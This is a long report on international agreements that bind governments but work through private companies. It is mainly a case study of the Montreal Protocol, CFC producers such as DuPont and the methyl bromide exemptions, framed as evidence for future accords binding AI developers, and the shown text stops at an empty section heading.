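# Agreements Carried Out by Private Companies, and What They Predict for Accords Binding AI Developers

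## How agreements between governments come to depend on companies

International agreements bind governments, but many of them concern things that companies make or hold. Chemical companies produced the gases that damage the ozone layer, private firms sell much of the equipment inside nuclear plants, and banks hold the capital that is supposed to absorb their losses. Such an agreement works only through a chain of steps in which governments agree on a limit, each government passes a law or issues guidance, a national regulator applies it, and companies change what they make, sell or disclose. The rules, bodies and routines along this chain make up a regime, whether or not the chain begins with a treaty.

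Artificial intelligence raises the question again because a few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading general-purpose models. According to a comparison reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private firms develop most AI and will probably keep doing so whatever governments decide. As of December 2026, no binding international accord covers these frontier AI developers. The closest is a Council of Europe convention, which OECD's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as the first legally binding international instrument in the field. Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists one ratification, by the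 European Union in May 2026, and no date of entry into force. Governments that join may choose how to treat companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has declared only that it will take "other appropriate measures". The EU's own rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported, but they are the law of one bloc. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, at a summit that produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither that channel nor the White House accord of the same month puts developers under a binding international duty, so most of the evidence on how such a duty would fare comes from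 other industries.

### From a treaty to a factory

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a 1987 treaty restricting those substances, shows the whole chain. Its article on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigeration and foam, begins "Each Party shall ensure". A party is a government or company that an agreement binds. Only governments are parties to this treaty, so it places no direct obligations on chemical companies.

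In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned the national limit into company limits, using the method set out in its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992). The original treaty froze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989 and halved them by 1998. EPA gave each producer and importer a baseline that matched its own 1986 business, then issued allowances each year for a percentage of that baseline, following the treaty's schedule. Because the treaty capped both production and consumption (production plus imports, minus exports), a producer needed one production allowance and one consumption allowance for every kilogram. A company with 20 kilograms of production allowances and 15 of consumption allowances could make only 15 kilograms. If it then exported 5 kilograms to another party to the treaty, EPA gave it 5 more kilograms of consumption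 allowances on proof of export, and it could make the remaining 5. Companies could trade allowances but not carry them over to the next period, and they had to report their output every quarter.

Such an arrangement can fail at any step. A government can stay out of the agreement entirely or join only part of it. The Montreal Protocol had 81 parties in July 1992, and its amendments bind only the governments that ratify them. A country could therefore be a party for CFCs but not for methyl chloroform, a solvent added by amendment in 1990.

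A government can also join an agreement and then be slow to pass the laws it requires. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4B* obliges every party to license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, starting in 2000 at the earliest. The number of parties to the relevant amendment with a licensing system rose from 124 in 2006 to 159 in 2008, according to the Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/35* and *Decision XX/14*. Part of the rise may come from countries that had only just ratified.

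A regulator can also work from false figures. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) cites evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whale catch figures to appear to be within its quotas. Sellers can evade a rule even when the law and the regulator are both sound, as traffickers in nuclear equipment have done with export controls.

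### Four forms of agreement

The Montreal Protocol takes the form that relies most on law, a treaty that national authorities apply through licences and quotas. Three other forms reach companies in different ways.

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their export controls without a treaty. They publish two sets of guidelines, one for nuclear exports and one for dual-use goods, which also have non-nuclear uses. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. The group's *About the NSG* explains that each government applies them under its own law and decides for itself on each export application. In the United States, a company that wants to sell reactor equipment abroad deals with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while the Department of Energy controls transfers of reactor technology and the Department of Commerce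 handles dual-use items, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Competition among sellers is the weak point, because buyers will go to a country with looser conditions unless all the relevant suppliers apply the same rules, according to a 2019 textbook on non-proliferation reprinted by AI Safety Fundamentals. The group therefore has a "no undercut" policy, under which governments undertake not to fill an order that another member has refused without consulting that member first.

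Bank regulation relies on standards that regulators write together and then adopt in their own countries. The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, has no supranational authority and that its decisions have no legal force. A bank therefore has no obligation under a standard until a national regulator adopts it. Members commit to putting the standards into their own rules by an agreed date and to undergoing reviews of whether they have done so.

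In the remaining form, the company itself signs the agreement. A clear example, though a domestic one, is the contract that 52 state and territory attorneys general and the four largest American tobacco companies signed in 1998 to end dozens of lawsuits over health care costs, according to NAAG's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. Among other things, the companies agreed to stop paying for product placement in films and selling clothes with brand logos, and they had to open industry documents to the public, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*. A contract avoids the slow process of legislation, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Heidi Heitkamp, then North Dakota's attorney general, told a hearing of the North Dakota Legislature (1999) that manufacturers outside the settlement were not subject to its advertising rules.

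### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means doing what the text of an agreement requires, while effectiveness is how far the agreement reduces the harm that prompted it. An agreement can achieve one without the other, and Raustiala gives an example of each case. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly the catch that the industry wanted anyway, so recorded compliance was nearly perfect but the quotas changed almost nothing. Most drivers break speed limits, yet traffic moves more slowly than it would without them. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the opening months, though most of the fast drivers came from other states.

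Raustiala defines effectiveness more narrowly than the measure above, as the desired change in behaviour that a rule causes, because so many other things affect the underlying harm. Measuring this still requires estimating what would have happened without the rule. For example, after the Soviet economy collapsed, the Soviet Union's successor states met many of their pollution commitments without doing anything to carry them out.

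Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) warn in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* against judging an agreement's success by its compliance record. Scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that consultation and technical help matter more than punishment. Downs and colleagues replied that governments choose which treaties to make, so they can comply well by choosing treaties that require little change. Similarly, a school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals can still play few wrong notes if it switches from Mahler to Haydn. They argued that agreements should be judged by their depth, meaning how far they require states to depart from what they would have done without them.

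A model of two countries cutting tariffs shows why depth and enforcement go together. Suppose that a country gains G by cheating once, and that its partner then retaliates for T periods, at a cost of L in each. Cheating does not pay as long as

G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ),

where δ is the weight a country puts on the next period relative to this one (0.95 in the example). As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation G grows faster than the benefit L that the cheat would forfeit, so the punishment has to last longer. With tariffs that start at 100 per cent, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent. Even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

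Downs and colleagues classed the Montreal Protocol as a shallow agreement, arguing that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before it was ratified. They relied on studies of the treaty's first years, and by 1990 the parties had already moved from halving CFCs to phasing them out. The general argument also has a weakness, which its proponents concede. It "fizzles" if few treaties involve a real temptation to cheat, and nobody can observe temptation directly. Their supporting evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of cases, all concerning states. Navies deliberately broke the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s (one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent), and governments that deepened their trade rules in the 1990s also made retaliation nearly automatic. Still, the reasoning applies fairly easily to companies. A firm that promises what it had already planned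 to do will keep its promise, so its record is weak evidence of how it would treat a costly one.

### Why a few companies can out-organise a public

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes are more likely to organise than large groups with small stakes. A campaign for or against a rule benefits everyone on the same side, including those who paid nothing towards it. A member will therefore bear the whole cost only if its share of the gain exceeds that cost.

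Suppose a rule would save 100 million consumers two dollars each and cost four companies 50 million dollars each, so that the total gain and the total loss are both 200 million dollars. If a campaign to stop the rule costs 5 million dollars and is likely to succeed, any one of the companies would profit from paying for all of it. To match that sum, 2.5 million consumers would have to give up their entire saving, and each of them would do better to let the others pay. The four companies can also see which of them has not contributed. Olson thought that large groups could still organise, mainly by offering members something that outsiders do not get. The theory therefore predicts who will argue over a rule, but not who will win.

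A concentrated stake, meaning a large gain or loss for a few firms, is a reason to expect lobbying. A rule is also easier to apply when it covers only a few firms. eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, part of the American federal code, lists the baselines by company name. Four companies held all of the production baseline for the five CFCs in the original treaty, about 329 million kilograms, and DuPont alone held half of it. EPA could therefore cap American production by monitoring four producers instead of refrigerator owners. But a small number of firms doesn't show which side they will take. The same list has only two producers of methyl bromide, a pesticide whose makers fought the treaty that CFC makers came to accept.

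Companies can influence governments through what they know as well as through lobbying. Lobbyists try to persuade the people who write or apply a rule, and others can counter them with their own arguments. But a company that controls a technology may be the only one to know whether a replacement is ready, how much a plant can produce or what an inspector would need to see. Even if it has never hired a lobbyist, officials depend on its answers until a rival or a public laboratory acquires the same knowledge. In practice, the two kinds of influence can be hard to separate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. Such concerns can influence a government whether or not the companies that own the trade secrets campaign.

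### Six features of an industry

These arguments suggest six questions to ask of any industry that an agreement is meant to change.

1. Concentration: how many companies account for most of the restricted activity? A handful is easier to supervise and quicker to organise.
2. Gain from the rule: would any leading company earn more with the rule than without it, for instance because it sells the replacement or because the rule burdens its rivals more?
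3. Substitute: is there a permitted product or method that a firm can sell or use in place of the restricted one, and at what cost?
4. Visibility of breaches: can outsiders detect a violation without the violator's help? Anyone can see a cigarette advertisement on a billboard, while a laboratory can hide a great deal.
5. Control of outside supply: can the parties stop producers elsewhere from filling the gap? If they cannot, the result is leakage, restricted activity that moves to producers, places or products beyond the agreement's reach.
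6. Power of the home regulator: can the government of the country where the leading companies are based compel them to act, and is it willing to?

### Forecasting from a small set

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to forecast from. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. The class here is small, with seven cases: CFCs, methyl bromide, nuclear exports, inspections for chemical and biological weapons, bank capital, the tobacco control convention, and the settlements that cigarette makers signed. If four of the seven had succeeded, the base rate would be 57 per cent, and rescoring one case would move it by 14 points. The cases are also not independent, since CFCs and methyl bromide fall under the same treaty and two cases involve the tobacco industry. However carefully the cases are scored, the class leaves out agreements that an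 industry stopped before governments could conclude them, so the base rate probably overstates the next attempt's chance of success.

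## CFC producers and the Montreal Protocol

CFCs came onto the market as a safety improvement. Around 1928, chemists working for General Motors identified them as refrigerants that do not burn and are barely toxic. The American chemical company DuPont helped perfect their manufacture and sold them as Freon. In later decades manufacturers also used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that the gases rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many molecules of ozone. Ozone shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts.

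DuPont had the most to lose if governments acted on the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s DuPont held more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont and other producers put $3 million to $5 million into academic research and asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. DuPont also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

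### From opposition to support

American consumers and their suppliers began abandoning CFC aerosols before the government banned them. In 1975 the household goods company SC Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost every American company had already switched by the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978. Most European governments refused to impose similar bans, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept their aerosol customers.

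Maxwell and Briscoe put the American producers' loss at about 20 per cent of the global market. This loss left them with more capacity than they could use. Prices did not rise in real terms for over a decade, and DuPont had to give large customers steep discounts on CFC-11 and CFC-12, the most widely used types.

According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont spent about $70 million looking for CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, but the candidates were too toxic or too expensive. In 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from earlier figures above 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules. As pressure to replace CFCs eased, DuPont stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that the substitutes could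 not compete because they cost more.

In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Models had predicted a slow decline over many decades, and nobody had yet shown what caused the hole. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began calculating how rising CFC production would affect ozone. Almost every scenario they tested led to significant ozone loss. EPA officials said at the time that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the director of the industry's lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 the Alliance endorsed a global limit on production, and DuPont followed.

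DuPont was still far from accepting a ban. Its scientists had recommended holding production at its existing level, and the company wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while EPA wanted ten. DuPont backed the September 1987 treaty, which only halved production, over a faster phase-out under American law. It also wanted assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

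European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. They accepted a limit only if it allowed some growth, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. Andersen and colleagues describe ICI as obstructive even after the signing. These writers helped run the treaty's expert panels and secretariat, so they are not neutral, but the European industry's own position papers from 1987 are consistent with their account.

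In March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had thinned by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within a week DuPont's management decided to stop making CFCs entirely. In June 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

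### Profit, science and the threat of regulation

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont changed sides mainly because of the profits it expected from substitutes. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become cheap bulk chemicals with thin margins. The company expected the replacements to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few firms had the engineering skill or the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make them. Buyers could afford the higher price because refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they would not pay it while CFCs remained available, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. Adil Najam of Boston University makes a similar argument in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*. He argues that CFC producers in countries such as India and China were becoming competitors, and that a limit would hurt them more than it hurt DuPont.

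The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Margins had been thin since the late 1970s and DuPont's chemists had identified several substitutes by then, yet the company closed the research programme instead of lobbying for a rule that would make the research profitable. Despite the expected gain, DuPont also asked for a transition two or three times as long as the EPA's. What changed between 1983 and 1986 was that the ozone hole was discovered and new American rules became more likely.

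DuPont said it followed the science. The timing partly supports this, because the company lost interest when scientists lowered their estimates and acted within days of the Ozone Trends Panel's report. An executive told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the 1988 decision. Even if that is true, it may prove little, since management had already settled on substitutes in 1986. Science alone does not explain the 1986 decision, because the aircraft measurements that tied the ozone hole to chlorine came just after governments signed the treaty in 1987. In 1986 DuPont was responding to its own models and to how it expected EPA to react to the alarm over Antarctica.

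A comparison with Europe suggests that domestic regulation mattered. ICI and Atochem had access to the same research as DuPont and, in the view of Maxwell and Briscoe, the same long-term interest in selling substitutes. They faced much less pressure from their governments and moved later. The comparison isn't clean, because the European companies still had the aerosol business that DuPont had lost. In 1987, cosmetic and convenience aerosols accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage each substance does to the ozone layer.

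Falkner attributes the rapid tightening of the treaty after 1987 to companies' "technological power", their ability to decide which alternatives exist and when. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they relied largely on industry to judge which deadlines were feasible. DuPont committed over $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. When it announced that it would phase out CFCs, governments could no longer treat a ban as technically impossible.

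The German producer Hoechst had a similar effect in Europe. It earned only 0.5 per cent of its turnover from CFCs and in April 1989 promised to stop making them by 1995. The German government then pressed the European Community to adopt the same date. It failed, but the Community, which had been delaying the phase-out, began arguing for an earlier one than the United States wanted. Parliament had also influenced Hoechst, which first accepted a phase-out in December 1988 in response to a parliamentary commission's call for a 95 per cent cut.

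Companies' investments also influenced which replacements governments allowed. The producers considered two families of chemicals. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain chlorine but harm ozone much less than CFCs do. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. DuPont and Atochem invested heavily in both. ICI put its new capacity into HFCs and tried to persuade the British government that an early switch to them was practical. The negotiating positions then nearly reversed. The United States, which had advocated strict limits on CFCs, wanted to allow HCFCs for a long time, while European governments other than France wanted to phase them out sooner.

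The threat of American regulation therefore best explains when DuPont acted, and the prospect of selling substitutes explains why it supported a treaty. Technological power explains the speed and loopholes of the later revisions well, but it cannot explain the events of 1986. The evidence for DuPont's motives is weaker than the evidence for its actions, because it comes partly from company officials recalling their own decisions. They denied, for example, that expiring patents had played any part.

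### What the producers lost

DuPont did not get the rule it wanted. Congress imposed a windfall profits tax on CFCs, which took part of the extra revenue producers would have earned as shrinking supply raised prices. The United States also brought its phase-out forward to the end of 1995, though DuPont had encouraged EPA to speed it up.

HCFCs were a more serious disappointment for DuPont, which had planned to meet as much as 40 per cent of future CFC demand with them. The company warned Congress that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990, and its limits included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used. DuPont had more success internationally. The London meeting set only a non-binding end date of 2040 for HCFCs, or 2020 if possible. By 1995 the parties had settled on 2020 for industrialised countries, with ten more years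 to service existing equipment.

CFC producers suffered their sharpest loss when electronics companies found alternatives to CFC-113, which they used to clean circuit boards. The electronics companies had at first insisted that they could not do without it, and chemical producers agreed that it would be the hardest CFC to replace. But the solvent was a small part of the cost of the finished product, and electronics firms were used to changing their processes. In 1988 AT&T and a partner announced a cleaning agent derived from natural materials, and other companies switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their soldering so that boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, according to figures Falkner cites. DuPont was still looking for a replacement for CFC-113, which Maxwell and Briscoe call the most profitable part of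 its remaining CFC business.

European aerosol makers also chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper, over HCFC-22. In Germany, Greenpeace worked with a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer on a refrigerator cooled by hydrocarbons. By 1996 the technology had 90 per cent of the German household market, which undercut Hoechst's plans for HFCs. It did not spread in North America, where safety rules effectively kept it out and manufacturers had already chosen an HFC.

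These defections may have offset most or all of the gain from higher prices. A producer charging 5 times the old price needs to sell only a fifth of the old tonnage to match its previous revenue. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15 per cent of the applications that had used ozone-depleting substances had moved to fluorinated substitutes. The rest had changed technology, contained the chemicals or done without. If applications are a fair guide to tonnage, which is uncertain, sales at 5 to 10 times the old price would bring in 75 to 150 per cent of the earlier revenue. In 1987 an expert team assembled by EPA also estimated that making the new chemicals would cost 3 to 5 times as much as CFCs, then priced at 1.30 to 1.75 dollars a kilogram. The rule therefore created a market for DuPont but did not guarantee that the company would be better off. CFCs had supplied only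 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so it could take the risk.

### How the treaty reached companies

The treaty's caps on production and consumption apply to a country's total for a group of chemicals, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone relative to CFC-11. With these weights the two totals are

production = Σ wᵢPᵢ

consumption = Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ + Iᵢ − Eᵢ),

where P, I and E are the tonnes of each chemical that a country produces, imports and exports, and w is its weight. CFC-12 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so a limit of 100 weighted tonnes allows 100 tonnes of CFC-12 or 125 tonnes of CFC-113. This lets a country cut first wherever cutting is cheapest. When its electronics firms gave up CFC-113, they left more room under the limit for refrigeration, where companies found change harder. Production for this purpose leaves out chemicals that factories destroy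 or use up entirely as raw material (feedstock) for other products.

The parties to the protocol could also quickly tighten the national limits that EPA and other regulators divided among companies. They could bring forward the deadline for a chemical already on the list through an adjustment, which binds every party without ratification. An amendment, which can add a chemical to the list, needs ratification. The parties adopted five amendments and six adjustments between 1990 and 2016. One adjustment, agreed in Copenhagen in 1992, moved the end of CFC production in industrialised countries from 2000 to 1996.

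Expert panels advised on each change, and the technology panel included specialists from industry. In 1989 it judged that countries could cut the five original CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000. Including industry specialists gave governments information they could not easily get elsewhere, but it also gave companies a say in what counted as feasible.

By the early 1990s the main producers were moving away from CFCs faster than some of their customers. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, the same year that American car makers intended to start introducing air conditioning that used an HFC. About 140 million cars on the road still needed CFCs for servicing. After the car industry lobbied the US government, it asked DuPont to continue production for another year.

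Developing countries had more time to comply and, from 1990, support from a Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries pay into the fund to cover the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as a refrigerator maker's extra expense in converting its production line. The fund helped to persuade China and India to join the Protocol. Developing and industrialised countries hold seven seats per group on the fund's executive committee, and decisions need a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group. Contributions had reached 5 billion dollars by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

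The protocol also reached these countries through multinational companies. In Thailand, for example, their export factories accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of ozone-depleting solvent use. The companies pledged to stop using these solvents abroad within a year of stopping at home, so a rule aimed at a parent company in a rich country also changed what its Thai subsidiary did.

The procedure for breaches deals only with governments. Each party reports its production and trade every year, and a committee of ten governments reviews the data, names parties that have missed their targets and recommends what to do. A government can report its own failure and ask for more time or technical help. Late and unreliable figures have been a problem, although the agencies that carry out the fund's projects can check some of them. The procedure comes close to the Chayeses' view that help works better than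 punishment, but the parties also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Frank Biermann of Utrecht University told GESDA that it is still unclear whether the money or the trade restrictions did more.

### Production and the ozone layer

Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 the parties had phased out 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. Downs and colleagues object that the treaty was shallow, and the fall in production does not by itself answer them, because some of it would have happened without the treaty. American aerosol makers had switched away from CFCs a decade before the treaty, and governments often set new deadlines after learning that industry was ahead of the old ones. In 1991 the treaty's experts predicted that CFC consumption would fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, three years before the deadline then in force.

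Refrigeration is the better test of the shallow-treaty argument. The sector's use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990 and fell only once a complete phase-out was on its way. DuPont had also given up on substitutes when it saw no rule coming, so it seems unlikely that companies would have replaced CFCs in cooling equipment nearly this fast on their own. The argument fits the 1987 text much better than the revised treaty.

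The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

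The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole's ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average maximum of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, and WMO (2026) ranks the hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later, an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026) quotes a scientist's estimate that this hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels, and still expects recovery later this century.

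The main new concern is the treaty's exemption for feedstock, which was left out of the limits on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of it would escape into the air. A country can therefore comply fully with its limits while its chemical plants leak substances that those limits do not count. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that such emissions are now holding back the ozone layer's recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

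The substitutes also created a climate problem, so the Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires countries to reduce HFCs, the chemicals that ICI and DuPont had raced to bring to market. Implementing the amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the 2022 assessment cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

### The six features in the CFC industry

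1. Concentration: high. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the business, and one count puts the number of manufacturers worldwide at only 15. The users were far more numerous and varied.
2. Gain from the rule: likely for the large producers, though smaller than they had hoped. Small producers in developing countries, which could not easily make the new chemicals, stood to lose.
3. Substitute: within reach but not ready. Chemists had identified candidates by the late 1970s, and companies needed a legal limit on CFCs before they would pay to develop them.
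4. Visibility of breaches: good for the world as a whole and weaker for a single factory. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, which is how they noticed unexplained emissions of CFC-11 in 2018, but tracing them to a source takes further work.
5. Control of outside supply: strong but incomplete. Trade restrictions discouraged governments from staying out, and every country had joined by 2009, although smuggling and Russia's missed deadline kept some illegal supply available in the 1990s.
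6. Power of the home regulator: strong in the United States, where agencies had already banned most CFC aerosols and EPA was prepared to go further. In Britain and France, governments protected their producers until late in the negotiations.

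## Methyl bromide: the same treaty with an industry that resisted

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil before planting to kill insects, fungi and tiny worms called nematodes. In the upper atmosphere it releases bromine, which destroys ozone much as chlorine does. The parties to the Montreal Protocol added it to the treaty in 1992. The same expert panels handled methyl bromide and CFCs, and the same agency regulated both in the United States, but methyl bromide's makers fought the phase-out. Californian strawberry growers still had permission to use it in 2016, eleven years after the deadline for industrialised countries.

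### A pesticide without a single replacement

The world produced 66,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991, the baseline year for later cuts, and the United States made about 25,500 of them, according to *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Morrissey, 2006), a report for Congress. About 80 per cent went into soil before planting, and most of the rest protected harvested goods such as grain, dried fruit and timber. The American dispute centred on tomatoes and strawberries. California grows 90 per cent of the country's strawberries, according to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation (2024).

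Because methyl bromide kills so many kinds of pest in one treatment, an alternative that controls only some of them can leave others to spread. Two Californian state agencies, CDFA and CalEPA (2012), reported that plant diseases seemed to be increasing in strawberry fields that had switched, and that growers had to return to methyl bromide after about three years. The treaty's own experts were more optimistic about alternatives. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau 2010) recounts that their methyl bromide committee had found alternatives for 95 per cent of uses by 1998, though its members continued to disagree about strawberries. The two views can both be partly right, since alternatives may exist for most uses and still fail in some growers' fields.

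The chemical's makers had no reason to settle the question. Members of one trade group, the Methyl Bromide Industry Panel, produced and imported all the methyl bromide in the United States, according to the group's law firm, Wiley Rein. Jonathan Banks, a co-chair of the expert committee, said the industry produced no alternatives and so had no business interest in them. Manufacturers nevertheless sat on the committee from the start. Gareau cites a history of the treaty in which the leaders of the expert process complained of obstruction. They had expected the same from CFC producers, but those companies did not obstruct them after joining their panels.

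Governments still tightened the schedule. In 1995 they agreed to end production in industrialised countries by 2010, and in 1997 they moved the date up to 2005, according to the Government of Canada. American law had set an earlier date, 2001, which would have left American growers without the chemical while European rivals still had it. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph, 2006), a federal appeals court opinion, explains that Congress removed this disadvantage by telling EPA to follow a schedule "not more stringent than" the treaty's.

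### How a critical use exemption worked

In 1997 the parties also set the terms on which governments could seek exemptions for methyl bromide from 2005 onwards. For CFCs, an exempted use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, the government making the request had to find that losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. New production was allowed only if, in addition, existing stocks were insufficient and users had taken every feasible step to reduce their needs.

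The first American round shows how the procedure worked.

1. In May 2002 EPA invited users to apply for 2005 and 2006. Growers filed 57 petitions, according to Morrissey.
2. Teams of biologists and economists at EPA reviewed the petitions. In February 2003 the government nominated about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses.
3. The expert committee and the treaty's technology panel assessed the nomination and made a recommendation. When the committee could not check a government's information, it gave that government the benefit of the doubt.
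4. The parties decided which uses and amounts to allow, and EPA then issued a rule that put the decision into effect at home.

Each round could take up to three years. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives the American nominations and approvals as shares of the 1991 baseline, and the last column compares the two.

| Year | Nominated (% of baseline) | Approved (% of baseline) | Approved (% of request) |
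|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 | 95 |
| 2006 | 35 | 32 | 91 |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 | 90 |
| 2008 | 23 | 21 | 91 |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 86 |
| 2010 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 95 |
| 2011 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 86 |
| 2012 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87 |
| 2013 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 88 |

The parties never cut an American request by more than 15 per cent. Over the nine years they approved a total of about 160 per cent of the baseline, or roughly 41,000 tonnes, part of which came from existing stocks.

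### The dispute over the first exemptions

The request for 2005 was contentious because the United States had already cut production to 30 per cent of the baseline, as the treaty required for 2003, and now wanted to raise it to almost 40. The expert committee recommended only a third of the request outright and gave the rest qualified support, according to CBS News' *Impasse On Ozone Curbs*. The European Community proposed capping every country's exemptions at 30 per cent. Mexico, Argentina and Guatemala objected that exemptions for rich countries would make it harder for their own farmers to compete.

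Governments failed to agree in Nairobi in November 2003. The Financial Times' *Treaty to protect ozone layer threatened* (2003) reported that Californian strawberry farmers left the meeting saying they would press Congress for legislation that flouted parts of the treaty. Twenty-one members of Congress had already introduced a bill to let the EPA grant exemptions that the parties had refused, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 15* (2003).

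The parties then held the treaty's first extraordinary meeting, in Montreal in March 2004, and broke the deadlock by setting separate caps on use and new production. American growers could use 8,942 tonnes, about 35 per cent of the baseline, but companies could produce or import only 7,659 tonnes, or 30 per cent. The other 1,283 tonnes had to come from stocks. A later supplement raised the total for 2005 to the 37 per cent in EPA's figures. The United States also wanted multi-year exemptions, but the parties approved them for 2005 only, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004) records.

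### Stockpiles and the limits of a treaty decision

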